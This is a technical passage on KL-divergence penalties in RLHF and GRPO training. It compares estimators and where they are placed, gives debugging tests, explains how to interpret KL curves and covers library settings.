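The true KL is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193, and its gradient is 0.222. With k1 in the reward, the expected gradient is 0.8 × 0.470 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.916) × (−0.8) = 0.222, which is correct. With k1 in the loss it is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The same calculation for the other arrangements gives:

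| Expected gradient | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward | 0.222 | −0.049 | −0.078 |
| In the loss | 0 | 0.222 | 0.300 |

k3 in the reward pushes this policy away from the reference. The policy should produce the second response more often, but k3 charges it 0.584 for doing so and only 0.095 for the first response. k1 gives the second response a bonus instead, because its log-ratio is negative. k2 has the same problem in the reward as k3, since neither can be negative.

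The direction of the error depends on the probabilities. If the reference gives the first response a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.2, k3 in the reward has an expected gradient of 0.030. This gradient points back towards the reference, but it is smaller than the true gradient of 0.130.

The two k3 entries in the table add up to 0.222 because together they are the full gradient of an unbiased estimate. Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss is therefore correct when the samples come from the current policy. Shah and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with β = 0.1, and it outperformed k3 in the loss alone.

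### What k3 in the loss optimises

GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss, where its expected gradient in the example is 0.300 instead of 0.222. This is the exact gradient of a different quantity, the KL divergence of the reference from the policy. The derivative of k3 is (1 − r) · ∇ log π, where r is the reference probability divided by the policy probability. The 1 contributes nothing on average, and the remaining term is

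−Σ π(y) · (π_ref(y)/π(y)) · ∇ log π(y) = −Σ π_ref(y) · ∇ log π(y) = ∇ KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Tang and Munos call this divergence the reverse KL, while Shah and colleagues call it the forward KL.

Both divergences are zero only when the policy equals the reference, so k3 in the loss restrains the policy. With a task reward, though, it leads to a different final policy from the intended objective. Suppose the reference gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, and β is 0.1. Under the intended objective, the best policy gives the worse response a probability of about 0.00005. With k3 in the loss, that probability is about 0.048, roughly a thousand times as high, because the divergence that k3 minimises becomes very large if the policy almost stops producing a response that the reference would produce.

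k3 pulls less strongly on responses that the policy has made more likely. If the policy gives a response 100 times the reference's probability, the correct gradient multiplies ∇ log π by 4.6, but k3 multiplies it by 0.99 and can never exceed 1. If the policy gives a response a hundredth of the reference's probability, the factors are −4.6 and −99. Such samples are rare, but one can dominate a batch. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* describes k3 in the loss as a first-order approximation of the correct gradient, which is accurate only when the two models are close.

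Tang and Munos regard the restraining effect as incidental. They consider the estimate k1 + λ(r − 1), which is unbiased for every value of λ and equals k3 at λ = 1. When the code differentiates this estimate, the expected gradient is λ times that of k3. At λ = 0 the expected gradient is zero, so the penalty does not restrain the policy. At λ = −1 the estimate still averages 0.193 in the two-outcome example, but its gradient is −0.300, so it pushes the policy away from the reference. A test of the KL value would pass for all three values of λ.

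Tang and Munos call this change of divergence a bug. Zhang and colleagues noted it in a concurrent 2025 paper and discussed it as part of the design of such penalties. A developer may reasonably choose the divergence that k3 minimises, but β then has a different meaning, so the developer should report which divergence the penalty minimises.

### Averaging the penalty's gradient

The faster test measures the penalty's gradient without updating the weights. It needs a policy that differs from the reference, such as a checkpoint from an earlier run, because a correct penalty's gradient averages to zero when the two are equal. You set the task reward to zero, run the trainer's loss on a batch of fresh samples and read the gradient. If it is exactly zero, the penalty has no effect on the policy, possibly because the code has detached the policy's log-probabilities from the weights.

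A non-zero gradient is not enough to pass the test. In the two-outcome example, k1 in the loss gives a gradient of 0.2 or −0.8 on every sample, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The average of four samples has a standard error of 0.2, nearly as large as the true KL gradient of 0.222. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 1,600 samples.

The change in the averaged gradient's norm as the number of samples grows shows whether the gradient contains anything besides noise. With four times as many samples, the norm falls by about half if the gradient is pure noise, but stays almost the same if there is a real pull. The samples should be independent, so each batch needs new responses.

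The averaged gradient g should also have a positive dot product with d, the policy's weights minus the reference's weights, because a small step against g then moves the policy's weights closer to the reference's. This check is reliable when the policy is close to the reference. Further away, a policy can reduce its KL without moving its weights straight back.

A more direct comparison uses the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position. The code can compute this by summing over the vocabulary:

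```
logp = log_softmax(policy_logits, dim=-1)
logq = log_softmax(reference_logits, dim=-1).detach()
exact_kl = (logp.exp() * (logp - logq)).sum(-1)     # one value per token
exact_kl = (exact_kl * mask).sum() / mask.sum()
exact_kl.backward()
```

Differentiating this formula gives both parts of the gradient for each token, because it contains the policy's probabilities. If the loss includes a per-token penalty and the trainer averages over tokens in the same way, the trainer's averaged gradient should point in nearly the same direction as this one for k2. For k3 the two should agree less closely, and for k1 the trainer's gradient should shrink towards zero as the number of samples grows. If the penalty is in the reward, the match will be looser even if the code is correct, because that gradient also includes each token's effect on later ones.

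### Training on the penalty alone

The fuller test runs the trainer itself, including its optimizer, with no task reward:

```
policy = load(drifted_checkpoint)           # differs from the reference
before = measure_kl(policy, reference)      # separate script, new responses
for step in range(50):
    batch = generate(policy, prompts)
    batch.score = 0                         # no task reward
    trainer.update(batch)                   # the trainer's own penalty
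after = measure_kl(policy, reference)
```

The KL should fall by clearly more than the measurement noise, which you can estimate by measuring the starting policy's KL several times with different samples. The measurement needs newly sampled responses and its own code, because an error in a mask or log-probabilities shared with the trainer could make the KL appear to fall when it hasn't.

Anything else that contributes to the gradient should be off, including entropy bonuses, length penalties and weight decay. Filters that discard prompts whose responses all score the same must also be off, or they will discard every prompt.

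On the two-outcome example, ten steps along the expected gradient with a step size of 1 give these results:

| Arrangement | KL at the start | KL after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | 0.193 | 0.002 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| k1 in the loss | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.193 | 0.498 |

In a real run, putting k1 in the loss is unlikely to leave the KL unchanged, because each update contains noise. Adam, the usual optimizer, makes this worse because it divides the gradient by a running measure of its size, so even a small, purely random gradient produces updates of ordinary size. The policy then drifts randomly, and its KL from the reference can rise.

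| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The KL falls steadily | The penalty restrains the policy |
| The KL and the weights don't change | The penalty has no gradient |
| The KL wanders or drifts upwards | k1 in the loss |
| The KL rises steadily from the first steps | Wrong sign, or k2 or k3 in the reward |

Because Adam rescales the gradient, a penalty-only run looks much the same at β = 0.001 and β = 1. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has a similar effect when the penalty is in the reward. Passing the test therefore shows that the penalty pulls in the right direction, but not that it is strong enough to compete with a task reward. Checking its strength requires comparison runs at different values of β.

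### Published tests of the penalty alone

Tang and Munos ran this kind of test on a small problem with 100 possible outcomes. They started the policy away from the reference, estimated each gradient from four samples and repeated the experiment 100 times. The KL fell as expected with the correct gradient, fell more slowly with k3 in the loss, and rose with k1 in the loss. They attributed the rise to random drift.

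The next experiment added a reward, started the policy at the reference and measured its distance from the policy that maximises the intended objective. The correct gradient reduced this distance, and larger samples reduced it further. Using k1 or k3 in the loss did not bring the policy closer to that optimum. With k3, the policy instead converged on the optimum for the other divergence.

Their largest experiment tested the penalty alone on language models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the policy, a 70-billion-parameter one was the reference, and the only goal was to reduce the KL between them. The correct per-token gradient reduced the KL over time, while using k3 in the loss did little to reduce it.

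The difference between k3 in the loss and the correct gradient nearly disappeared when the policy began as a copy of the reference. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, and both methods reached about the same reward at a given KL. They suggest that the two divergences are almost equal while the policy stays close to the reference. k1 in the loss had a higher KL at the same reward, whatever the value of β. Ordinary RLHF also starts from a copy of the reference, so k3 in the loss may be adequate as long as the policy doesn't move far from it.

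*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* compared the estimates in GRPO runs on mathematics that always sampled responses from the current policy. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with β = 0.5, k1 in the loss produced training curves almost identical to those of a run without a KL penalty, even though such a large β would normally hold the policy back. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the run with k1 and the run without a penalty moved together at first, but the k1 run later drifted further from the reference.

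In the same experiments, k2 and k3 both restrained the policy, but k2 kept it closer to the reference and made the rewards less variable. On the larger model, k3 sometimes gave higher reward and accuracy in the early and middle stages. A weaker restraint normally lets the reward rise faster, so this doesn't make k3 the better penalty.

### Estimator and placement in full training runs

Shah and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, with k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss and β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used a simple policy-gradient method that sampled five responses per prompt and computed each response's baseline from the other four.

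| Arrangement | Gradient for the intended KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and a figure caption give conflicting results for 0.1. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as runs without a penalty, as expected if the penalty's gradient averages to zero. In that case, increasing β amplifies only the gradient's noise.

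Shah and colleagues next compared the two stable arrangements, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss. They tested the models on mathematics and, as out-of-domain tasks, on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. k1 in the reward did better on all of them. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative improvement over k3 in the loss was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on the science questions. For Llama, the improvement was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on science.

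The reason k1 in the reward did better is less clear. The same β pulls with different strength in the two arrangements, and Shah and colleagues found that lower values of β generally gave better results. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the difference in strength rather than from removing bias. Their follow-up measured the policy's entropy and its divergence from the base model, and neither explained the gap.

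A stable run with good scores doesn't show that the penalty is useful. On a code-reasoning task with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the run without a KL penalty did best. Using the k1 estimator in the loss or the k3 estimator in the reward tended to hurt performance on that task.

### The effect of a token on later tokens

Each token the policy generates changes the context for later tokens. A per-token penalty in the loss usually adjusts each token's probability based only on the log-ratio at that position, so it leaves out the divergence that the token leads to later.

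Suppose the policy and the reference each give the first tokens A and B a probability of 0.5. They agree after B, but after A they differ as in the two-outcome example, with a KL of 0.193. The policy could reduce its average KL by choosing A less often, and the gradient of the average KL with respect to the logit of A is 0.25 × 0.193 = 0.048. A per-token loss gives a gradient of zero on the first token because the log-ratio there is zero.

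The correct weight on each token's gradient is the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. When k1 is in the reward, policy-gradient code computes this sum if it adds up later rewards without discounting them. Putting k2 in the loss is exactly equivalent to putting k1 in the reward only if the code treats the whole response as one action, as the proof in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* does. If the code applies k2 to each token separately, it computes only part of the sequence gradient.

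This part mattered when the models differed greatly. In the 70-billion-to-8-billion-parameter experiment, Tang and Munos found that a whole-sequence gradient reduced the KL faster than the best per-token version. Reducing the noise in the whole-sequence gradient made the KL fall even faster.

Applying k3 to the whole response is unsafe because k3 includes the ratio r, which can become huge. If a response's log-ratio is −20, r is e²⁰, about 500 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which covers models that don't write strictly from left to right, replaced k3 with k2 for this reason. In its experiments on Sudoku puzzles, the choice of estimate was crucial to stable learning.

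### Samples from an older policy

The expected gradients so far assume that the current policy generated the responses. Many trainers collect a large batch of responses and make several updates from it, so after the first update the responses come from an older policy. Suppose the older policy gave the first response in the two-outcome example a probability of 0.7, and the current policy gives it 0.8.

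| Arrangement | Fresh samples | Older samples |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | 0 | −0.100 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.222 | 0.286 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.300 | 0.413 |
| k1 in the reward, computed at collection, in PPO before clipping | 0.222 | 0.136 |

k1 in the loss no longer averages to zero. It lowers the probability of whatever the older policy sampled, so it pushes the current policy further from the older one, wherever the reference is. This may help explain why Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the loss became less stable when they made several updates per batch.

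k2 has the smallest error of the three estimates in the loss here. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also states that its bias is generally smaller than that of k1 or k3 on older samples. PPO's ratio of current to older probability already corrects for the sampling. The remaining error in the last row arises because PPO reuses the log-ratios from when it collected the batch. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* recommends recalculating them on each pass.

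The same ratio can correct a penalty in the loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open-weight model, multiplies k3 by this ratio to avoid the very large, noisy updates that uncorrected k3 produces on tokens to which the current policy assigns much lower probability than the reference does. TRL offers this correction as `use_bias_correction_kl`.

The correction changes the gradient even with fresh samples, where the ratio equals 1, as long as gradients flow through the ratio. They add the missing term from the sampling, so the expected gradient for k3 becomes 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222. If the code detaches the ratio, the gradient stays at 0.300. The logged KL is the same in both cases, but the test of the averaged gradient can distinguish them.

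For long responses, this per-token correction still leaves out the effect on later tokens. A ratio for the whole response would include that effect, but Shah and colleagues note that such ratios vary too much on long sequences. They also tested asynchronous training, where one process generates responses while another updates the policy, so the samples are often several updates old. With a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles and β = 0.005, training was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. It was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward.

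### Library settings and fixes

Tang and Munos name TRL and open-instruct among the projects that differentiate a KL estimate as a loss, and find the same practice in the pseudocode of several papers, including the one that introduced GRPO. Users of these libraries can check which estimate their code uses in the line that computes the penalty. Differentiating k3 restrains the policy but optimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, while differentiating k1 has no useful effect.

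In verl, the name `kl` can be misleading. It stands for k1, which is right for `algorithm.kl_penalty`, the setting for the penalty in the reward, but wrong for `kl_loss_type`, the setting for the penalty in the loss. To use k1 in the reward, Shah and colleagues recommend setting `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward` to True and `algorithm.kl_penalty` to `kl`. In OpenRLHF, they recommend choosing k1 and leaving the loss switch off.

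For a penalty in the loss, k2 needs no special code. verl's `k3+` option, which pairs the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, is an alternative for people who want to log k3. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* defines the combination, which one line of code can produce:

```
loss_kl = k2 - k2.detach() + k3.detach()
```

The two k2 terms cancel in the value, and only the first has a gradient. In the two-outcome example, this gives an average value of 0.193 and an expected gradient of 0.222, both correct. Someone who reads only the logged KL couldn't tell this penalty from ordinary k3.

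## Reading the KL curve: negative, flat and rising values

The KL curve of a full run shows how far the policy moves when it is trained with both a real reward and the penalty. A penalty-only test cannot show this. The same shape can have several causes, so the curve is most useful for deciding what to check next.

### A healthy curve with a fixed β

If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the KL starts near zero and rises, then rises more slowly. The rise is also gradual at first because, for small changes, the KL grows with the square of the distance from the reference.

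The curve rises more slowly later in training because each extra nat of KL adds less reward. If the scores of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of K nats can raise the average score by at most √(2K).

| KL per response | Largest gain in score | Gain from one more nat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.05 |

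Each additional nat of KL lowers the objective by β. The penalty therefore balances the reward at 50 nats if β is 0.1 and at 200 nats if β is 0.05, so halving β quadruples the KL at which they balance. Few reward models give scores 10 or 20 standard deviations above the average, as these levels would require, so real curves tend to level off at a lower KL. Many runs also end before they reach a balance, so a curve that is still climbing slowly at the end doesn't by itself indicate a fault.

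The KL curve can also level off without a working penalty. OpenAI's original code, as Huang and colleagues describe it, lowers the learning rate to zero over the run, which flattens the curve at the end. Plotting the learning rate alongside KL helps show whether this caused the plateau.

### Why no single KL value suits every run

TRL's older training FAQ recommended keeping the KL between 0 and 10. The sample settings on the same page limit responses to 32 tokens, and the range is reasonable for responses that short. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still gives 3 to 10 as the healthy range in 2026, when many responses are thousands of tokens long. Over 1,000 tokens, a KL of 10 nats averages only 0.01 nats per token.

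The reported KL depends heavily on response length and on whether the code sums or averages over tokens. For example, *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason over images, aims for a per-token KL of 0.15. Summed over a 1,000-token response, that would be 150 nats.

| Run | KL per response | Response length | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment task, target | 8 | 24 tokens | 0.33 |
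| Huang and colleagues, sentiment task, target | 6 | 24 tokens | 0.25 |
| Huang and colleagues, two summarisation runs | About 50 and 85 | Up to 53 tokens | At least 0.9 and 1.6 |
| *Pixelis*, target | Depends on length | Varies | 0.15 |

How far the policy moves from its reference also depends on the task and the reward model. A policy trained only to sound more cheerful can stay closer to its reference than one trained to use a new format. A noisy or easily exploited reward model can move the policy much further away.

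Fixed warning thresholds are therefore risky. The example code in *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) warns when the KL exceeds 0.5, and it applies that limit to `objective/kl`, `kl` and `policy/approxkl_avg` alike. In TRL, `objective/kl` is a sum over the response, `kl` is an average per token, and `policy/approxkl_avg` doesn't involve the reference model at all. The code also stores all the readings in one list before it fits a trend, so in a PPO run the list would alternate between two different quantities. A better baseline is an earlier run with the same task, response length and KL estimator.

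### When a negative value is a fault

A single response can have a negative k1, but large negative values should be very rare. If the code samples from the same distribution that it scores, the probability of a log-ratio of −c or lower is at most e⁻ᶜ. The policy gives each such response at most e⁻ᶜ times the reference's probability, and the reference's probabilities for these responses sum to at most 1, so the policy's sum to at most e⁻ᶜ. A log-ratio of −2 or lower can therefore occur in up to 14 per cent of responses, but −10 or lower in no more than about one in 22,000. The same limit applies to single tokens.

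The average over a batch can also fall below zero by chance, mainly early in training. If the log-ratios follow a normal distribution, their variance is twice the KL. With 64 responses and a true KL of 0.02 nats, the standard error is 0.025, and about one batch in five has a negative average. At a true KL of 2 nats, the expected average is eight standard errors above zero, so a negative average would practically never happen.

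If the batch average of the KL estimate stays negative, the tokens were not sampled from the distribution that the code scores. Unmasked padding is one cause. Hugging Face's training FAQ lists two others, top-k sampling and a minimum generation length.

### Top-k sampling

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each position and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. In the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a user asks why this should make the KL negative, but nobody explains it. An example with three tokens and k = 2 shows why.

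| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Reference probability | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Log-ratio (k1) | −0.182 | −0.154 | +1.386 |
| k3 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.636 |
| Probability under top-two sampling | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |

The true KL is 0.5 × (−0.182) + 0.3 × (−0.154) + 0.2 × 1.386 = +0.140. The only positive term comes from token 3, which is four times as likely under the policy as under the reference. Top-two sampling never produces that token, so the average k1 is 0.625 × (−0.182) + 0.375 × (−0.154) = −0.172.

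On the same samples, k3 averages +0.016, about a ninth of the true KL. That value would be normal for a policy close to its reference, so this fault can go unnoticed if the trainer logs only k3. The average k1 is worth logging as well, whichever estimate the penalty uses.

When the penalty is part of the reward, a negative reading becomes a bonus, which the policy can increase by moving more probability to the token that the sampler drops. If the policy's probabilities change to 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the average k1 falls to −0.295 while the true KL rises to 0.362. At β = 0.1, the bonus over 100 such tokens grows from 1.7 to 2.9, even though the policy has moved further from the reference. Hugging Face warns that exploiting such a bug can be much easier for the policy than learning the reward function.

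Truncated sampling can also flatten the policy without any KL bonus. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model with top-k and top-p sampling and no KL penalty (*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*). The policy's entropy rose when they counted overlong responses as failures and fell when they left those responses out of the loss. The two kinds of run were indistinguishable with exact sampling. They differ under truncated sampling because a constant added to every advantage no longer cancels on average, and a negative constant pushes the policy away from the sampler. This flattens the policy, which is what lowers the k1 reading in the three-token example.

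Lowering the temperature only during generation has a milder effect. If the code samples the three tokens at temperature 0.5 but computes both models' log-probabilities at temperature 1, the average k1 is −0.011.

### Minimum length and older samples

A minimum length setting blocks the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. Suppose the reference gives that token a probability of 0.01 at each blocked position and the policy learns to give it 0.99, leaving the other tokens in their old proportions. Every other token then has a log-ratio of log(0.01/0.99) = −4.6. The sampler rescales the remaining probabilities, so the text it produces at those positions doesn't change. Over 30 blocked positions the log-ratios sum to −138, and at β = 0.05 the KL term adds 6.9 to the policy's reward.

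The FAQ version quoted in the forum thread correctly describes a high probability on the end-of-text token and low probabilities on the other tokens. Hugging Face's later copy swaps them, which would make the KL positive.

For PPO, the FAQ recommends plain sampling, with `top_k` at 0, `top_p` at 1.0 and `min_length` at −1. Its settings also reuse the end-of-text token for padding, so the mask must distinguish padding from a real end-of-text token. If a run needs truncated sampling, the trainer can rescale the policy's probabilities over the tokens the sampler kept. Wang and colleagues found that this removed the drift in entropy, whereas weighting each token by an importance ratio left 98 per cent of it. In the three-token example, the policy's rescaled probabilities give a KL of +0.051 from the full reference. Nearly all of that comes from the truncation, so the KL would be almost the same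 if the two models were identical.

Samples from an older policy can produce a negative average even with plain sampling. If the old policy wrote the responses and the code scores them with the new one, then

average k1 = KL(π_old ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_old ‖ π_new)

In trainers that recompute the log-ratio on every pass, the average log-ratio cannot be positive after one update on the first batch, because the old policy equals the reference. This effect should fade once the policy is further from the reference than one batch of updates can move it.

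Huang and colleagues suggest that overly aggressive optimiser steps might cause many of the reported cases of negative KL, because a large early penalty encourages the policy to optimise the KL term instead of the score. But with plain sampling and log-ratios computed at collection time, no optimiser step can make the expected k1 negative, and large steps can only worsen an existing mismatch.

### A reported KL of −5,529.82

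*Unstable PPO training*, another thread on Hugging Face's forum, describes an extreme case. A user was training a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters to answer questions from a given context. The reward came from a classifier that judged whether a paragraph could answer a question. The user had removed the classifier's final sigmoid, so its scores were unbounded.

TRL warned that the KL was −5,529.82 and skipped a batch because its average probability ratio, 2,373,949,488,889,856, exceeded the limit of 10. The run then failed with NaN values. With logging switched off, it failed during text generation instead.

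The user had changed the model's data type, set a minimum output length, set the end-of-text token explicitly and changed the gradient accumulation. None of this helped, and a lower learning rate only delayed the failure. No one in the thread identified a cause.

A policy that merely drifted too far could not have produced these numbers. With plain sampling, a response with a log-ratio of −5,529 has a probability of at most e⁻⁵⁵²⁹, so either the sampled and scored distributions differed or the log-probabilities were corrupt. The average ratio compares the policy with its own earlier version, which suggests a problem beyond the reference model. For that average to exceed 10¹⁵, at least one log-probability must have changed by about 35 nats or more.

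Setting a minimum length is a known cause of negative KL, but the user seems to have added it as an attempted fix, so it may not explain the original failure. The fault appeared later at a lower learning rate, which suggests that it grew during training. Unbounded scores could have contributed by causing very large updates. It would be sensible to check the step-zero KL in 32-bit precision first, then try plain sampling without a minimum length, and then run training with the scores clipped to a narrow range.

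### A flat line at zero

von Csefalvay reads a KL near zero throughout training as a sign that β is too high. That is one possibility, but a reference that shares the policy's weights gives the same line, and so does a policy that hasn't trained.

Scoring fixed text identifies the last two. If β is far too high, the KL is small but still measurable. For example, if reward scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the KL at β = 2 settles at 0.125 nats per response. This looks like zero on an axis that runs to 10, so a logarithmic axis is better.

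*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's report on InstructGPT, reports poor human ratings with a KL coefficient of 2 and the best ratings at about 0.01 to 0.02. An overly strong penalty still meets the five conditions for being active, but the policy can change little in response to the reward.

### A flat line above zero, and the adaptive controller

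A line that settles at a positive level may mean that the penalty and the reward have reached a balance. It may also mean that an adaptive controller is holding the KL at its target. The controller of Ziegler and colleagues works like verl's, but with a fixed factor of 0.1 in place of the steps divided by the horizon:

e = clip(KL/target − 1, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

KL is the divergence from the original model. For the sentiment task, Huang and colleagues list a starting β of 0.15 and a target of 6 nats. If the measured KL is 9, the error is 9/6 − 1 = 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2, and the new β is 0.15 × 1.02 = 0.153. If the KL is 6.3, the error is 0.05, and β rises only to 0.15075.

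The clip limits changes in β to 2 per cent per update, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. The controller is suited to slow drift. If the KL rises sharply within 20 updates, β can grow by at most 49 per cent in that time.

The logged β shows whether the controller works. The KL starts near zero, below the target, so a controller such as PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* should lower β at first. After 50 updates with the KL well below the target, β has fallen from 0.15 to 0.055.

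| Logged β | Logged KL | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls, then rises and settles | Reaches the target and stays near it | The controller works |
| Falls throughout | Stays below the target | The policy has moved little, or the controller receives the wrong KL |
| Rises throughout | Keeps rising above the target | The penalty doesn't pull the policy back |
| Never changes | Any shape | The controller is off, or β started at zero |

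A controller can easily receive the wrong KL. The explanation by Huang and colleagues refers to the KL between the current policy and the previous one, so code based on it would give the controller the small KL between updates. They measured this KL at about 0.0004 with OpenAI's code. With a target of 6, the error would stay at −0.2, and β would shrink by a factor of about 24,000 over 500 updates. Comparing a per-token KL with a per-response target can cause the same decline in β, as can a persistently negative k1.

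If β rises without affecting the KL, that is strong evidence that the penalty is broken. At 2 per cent per update, β grows a hundredfold in about 230 updates. If the KL still climbs after that, the likely causes are a penalty term that never reaches the gradient or the use of the k1 estimator in the loss.

*Pixelis* uses a controller that also responds to the accumulated error and to the latest change in the error. It smooths the measured KL, then adjusts β between 0.001 and 100 to keep the per-token KL between 0.10 and 0.20. If β stays at either limit, the controller can no longer correct the KL in that direction.

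KL controllers are now uncommon. According to Lambert, TRL still had one in version 0.11.4 but dropped it in the later rewrite. In a recent run, a flat line above zero is therefore more likely to reflect a balance between the reward and the KL penalty, a reward that has stopped improving or a learning rate near zero than a controller. The line can also be flat because the trainer synchronises the reference with the policy.

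### A line that keeps rising

A steady rise in KL can mean that β is too low or that the code applies no penalty, as in the OLMo 2 run with β = 0. You can tell which from the resolved settings and the logged totals. When the penalty is in the reward, it also helps to divide the increase in score by the increase in sequence KL between two points in the run.

Suppose the score rises from 2.0 to 3.0 while the KL rises from 10 to 20. The score increases by 0.1 per nat, and the penalty at β = 0.05 subtracts only 0.05 per nat, so optimizing the objective should raise the KL. If the score rises only to 2.2, it increases by 0.02 per nat and the total reward falls by 0.3. If the penalty is working, that should not continue for long.

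Correct code can produce a high KL. Lambert says that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model, but Huang and colleagues report two summarisation runs at about 50 and 85 nats that had a KL penalty with β = 0.05. The penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 from the policies' rewards, but their total reward was still higher than in the other runs. GPT preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time. The models had 1 billion parameters, and reward models of that size matched GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40 per cent of the time. The penalty worked as written, but β was too low for such a poor reward model.

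Longer responses can raise the sequence KL too. A per-token curve that stays flat shows that length explains the rise.

Sudden jumps in KL often come from updates that are too large. Huang and colleagues found that PyTorch's Adam optimiser took much larger early steps than the TensorFlow version in OpenAI's code, even with the same settings. Both add a small constant, epsilon, to the denominator of each step, but PyTorch's formula makes its effect much smaller early in training. After two epochs, the KL between updates was about six times as large. With GPT-2 XL, the KL from the reference spiked to 17.5 in one run. Using a TensorFlow-style Adam brought the early measurements in line with OpenAI's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends cutting the learning rate by a factor of two to five after a KL explosion, and clipping gradients if one bad batch caused it.

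### A few extreme tokens

An average can also rise because of a handful of tokens. If 999 tokens have a log-ratio of 0.01 and one has 20, the per-token mean is 0.030. It has tripled, although 99.9 per cent of the tokens haven't changed. Plotting the largest and smallest log-ratios beside the mean exposes this:

```
log_ratio = (logp_policy - logp_ref)[mask == 1]
log("kl/mean", log_ratio.mean())
log("kl/largest", log_ratio.max())
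log("kl/smallest", log_ratio.min())
```

On several GPUs, the trainer has to combine these values with a maximum and a minimum, because averaging them would hide the extremes again.

A limit on the largest value also has the advantage of not depending on response length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this property to decide which responses to drop from an update, and suggests combining a limit on the maximum with one on the average. The paper measures KL between the policy that generated the text and the policy being trained, but the point about length also applies to KL against the reference policy.

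A log-ratio of +20 means that the policy strongly favours a token that the reference almost rules out, such as the first word of a stock phrase that earns reward. Decoding the token with some context usually shows whether this has happened. A log-ratio of −20 should occur at most about twice in a billion tokens under plain sampling, so it suggests a fault in sampling, scoring or precision.

k3 reacts very differently to the two signs. At +20 it is only 19, but a single token at −20 lifts the mean over 1,000 tokens to about 485,000. A huge isolated spike in a k3 curve is therefore more likely to come from one very negative log-ratio than from a policy that has moved away from the reference.

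| Curve | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Starts near zero, rises, then slows | A working penalty; a falling learning rate; a reward that has stopped improving | Compare with a run at β = 0 |
| Average k1 stays negative | Top-k or top-p sampling; a minimum length; unmasked padding; samples from an older policy | Switch to plain sampling, then inspect the mask and the smallest log-ratio |
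| Exactly zero | Shared weights; an empty mask; a KL that the code never computes; no training | Score fixed text and compare the policy's weights with their starting values |
| Slightly above zero, with little change in reward | β far too high; a very low learning rate | Use a logarithmic axis and lower β tenfold in a short run |
| Flat at a positive level | A balance with the reward; a controller; a synchronised reference | Plot β and the learning rate, and check the reference for updates |
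| Rises steadily | β too low; no penalty; longer responses | Read the resolved β, then compare the score gained per nat with it |
| Jumps suddenly | Updates that are too large; an unusual batch; a few extreme tokens | Plot the largest and smallest log-ratios and decode those tokens |

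## Training runs with the coefficient set to zero and set very high

The KL curve of a single run shows how far the policy moved, but not how far it would have moved without the penalty. To find out, you can repeat a short training run with β set to zero, to its intended value, and to a value high enough to overwhelm the reward, keeping everything else the same. If the penalty is active, the high setting holds the KL near zero and the reward barely rises. If the policy moves just as far in all three runs, β probably isn't being applied in the objective.

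This check covers everything between the configuration file and the weights, including code that the unit tests don't run. It can't show which part has failed, so it works best after the checks that take less compute.

### What the optimal policy predicts

The formula for the best possible policy shows how large a difference to expect. Lambert derives it by dividing the RLHF objective by −β, which turns it into a quantity to minimise. For one prompt, this is

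KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E[r(x, y)]/β = E[ log π(y | x) − log( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

The product inside the last logarithm is not a probability distribution, because its values don't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum over all responses, Z(x), gives one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

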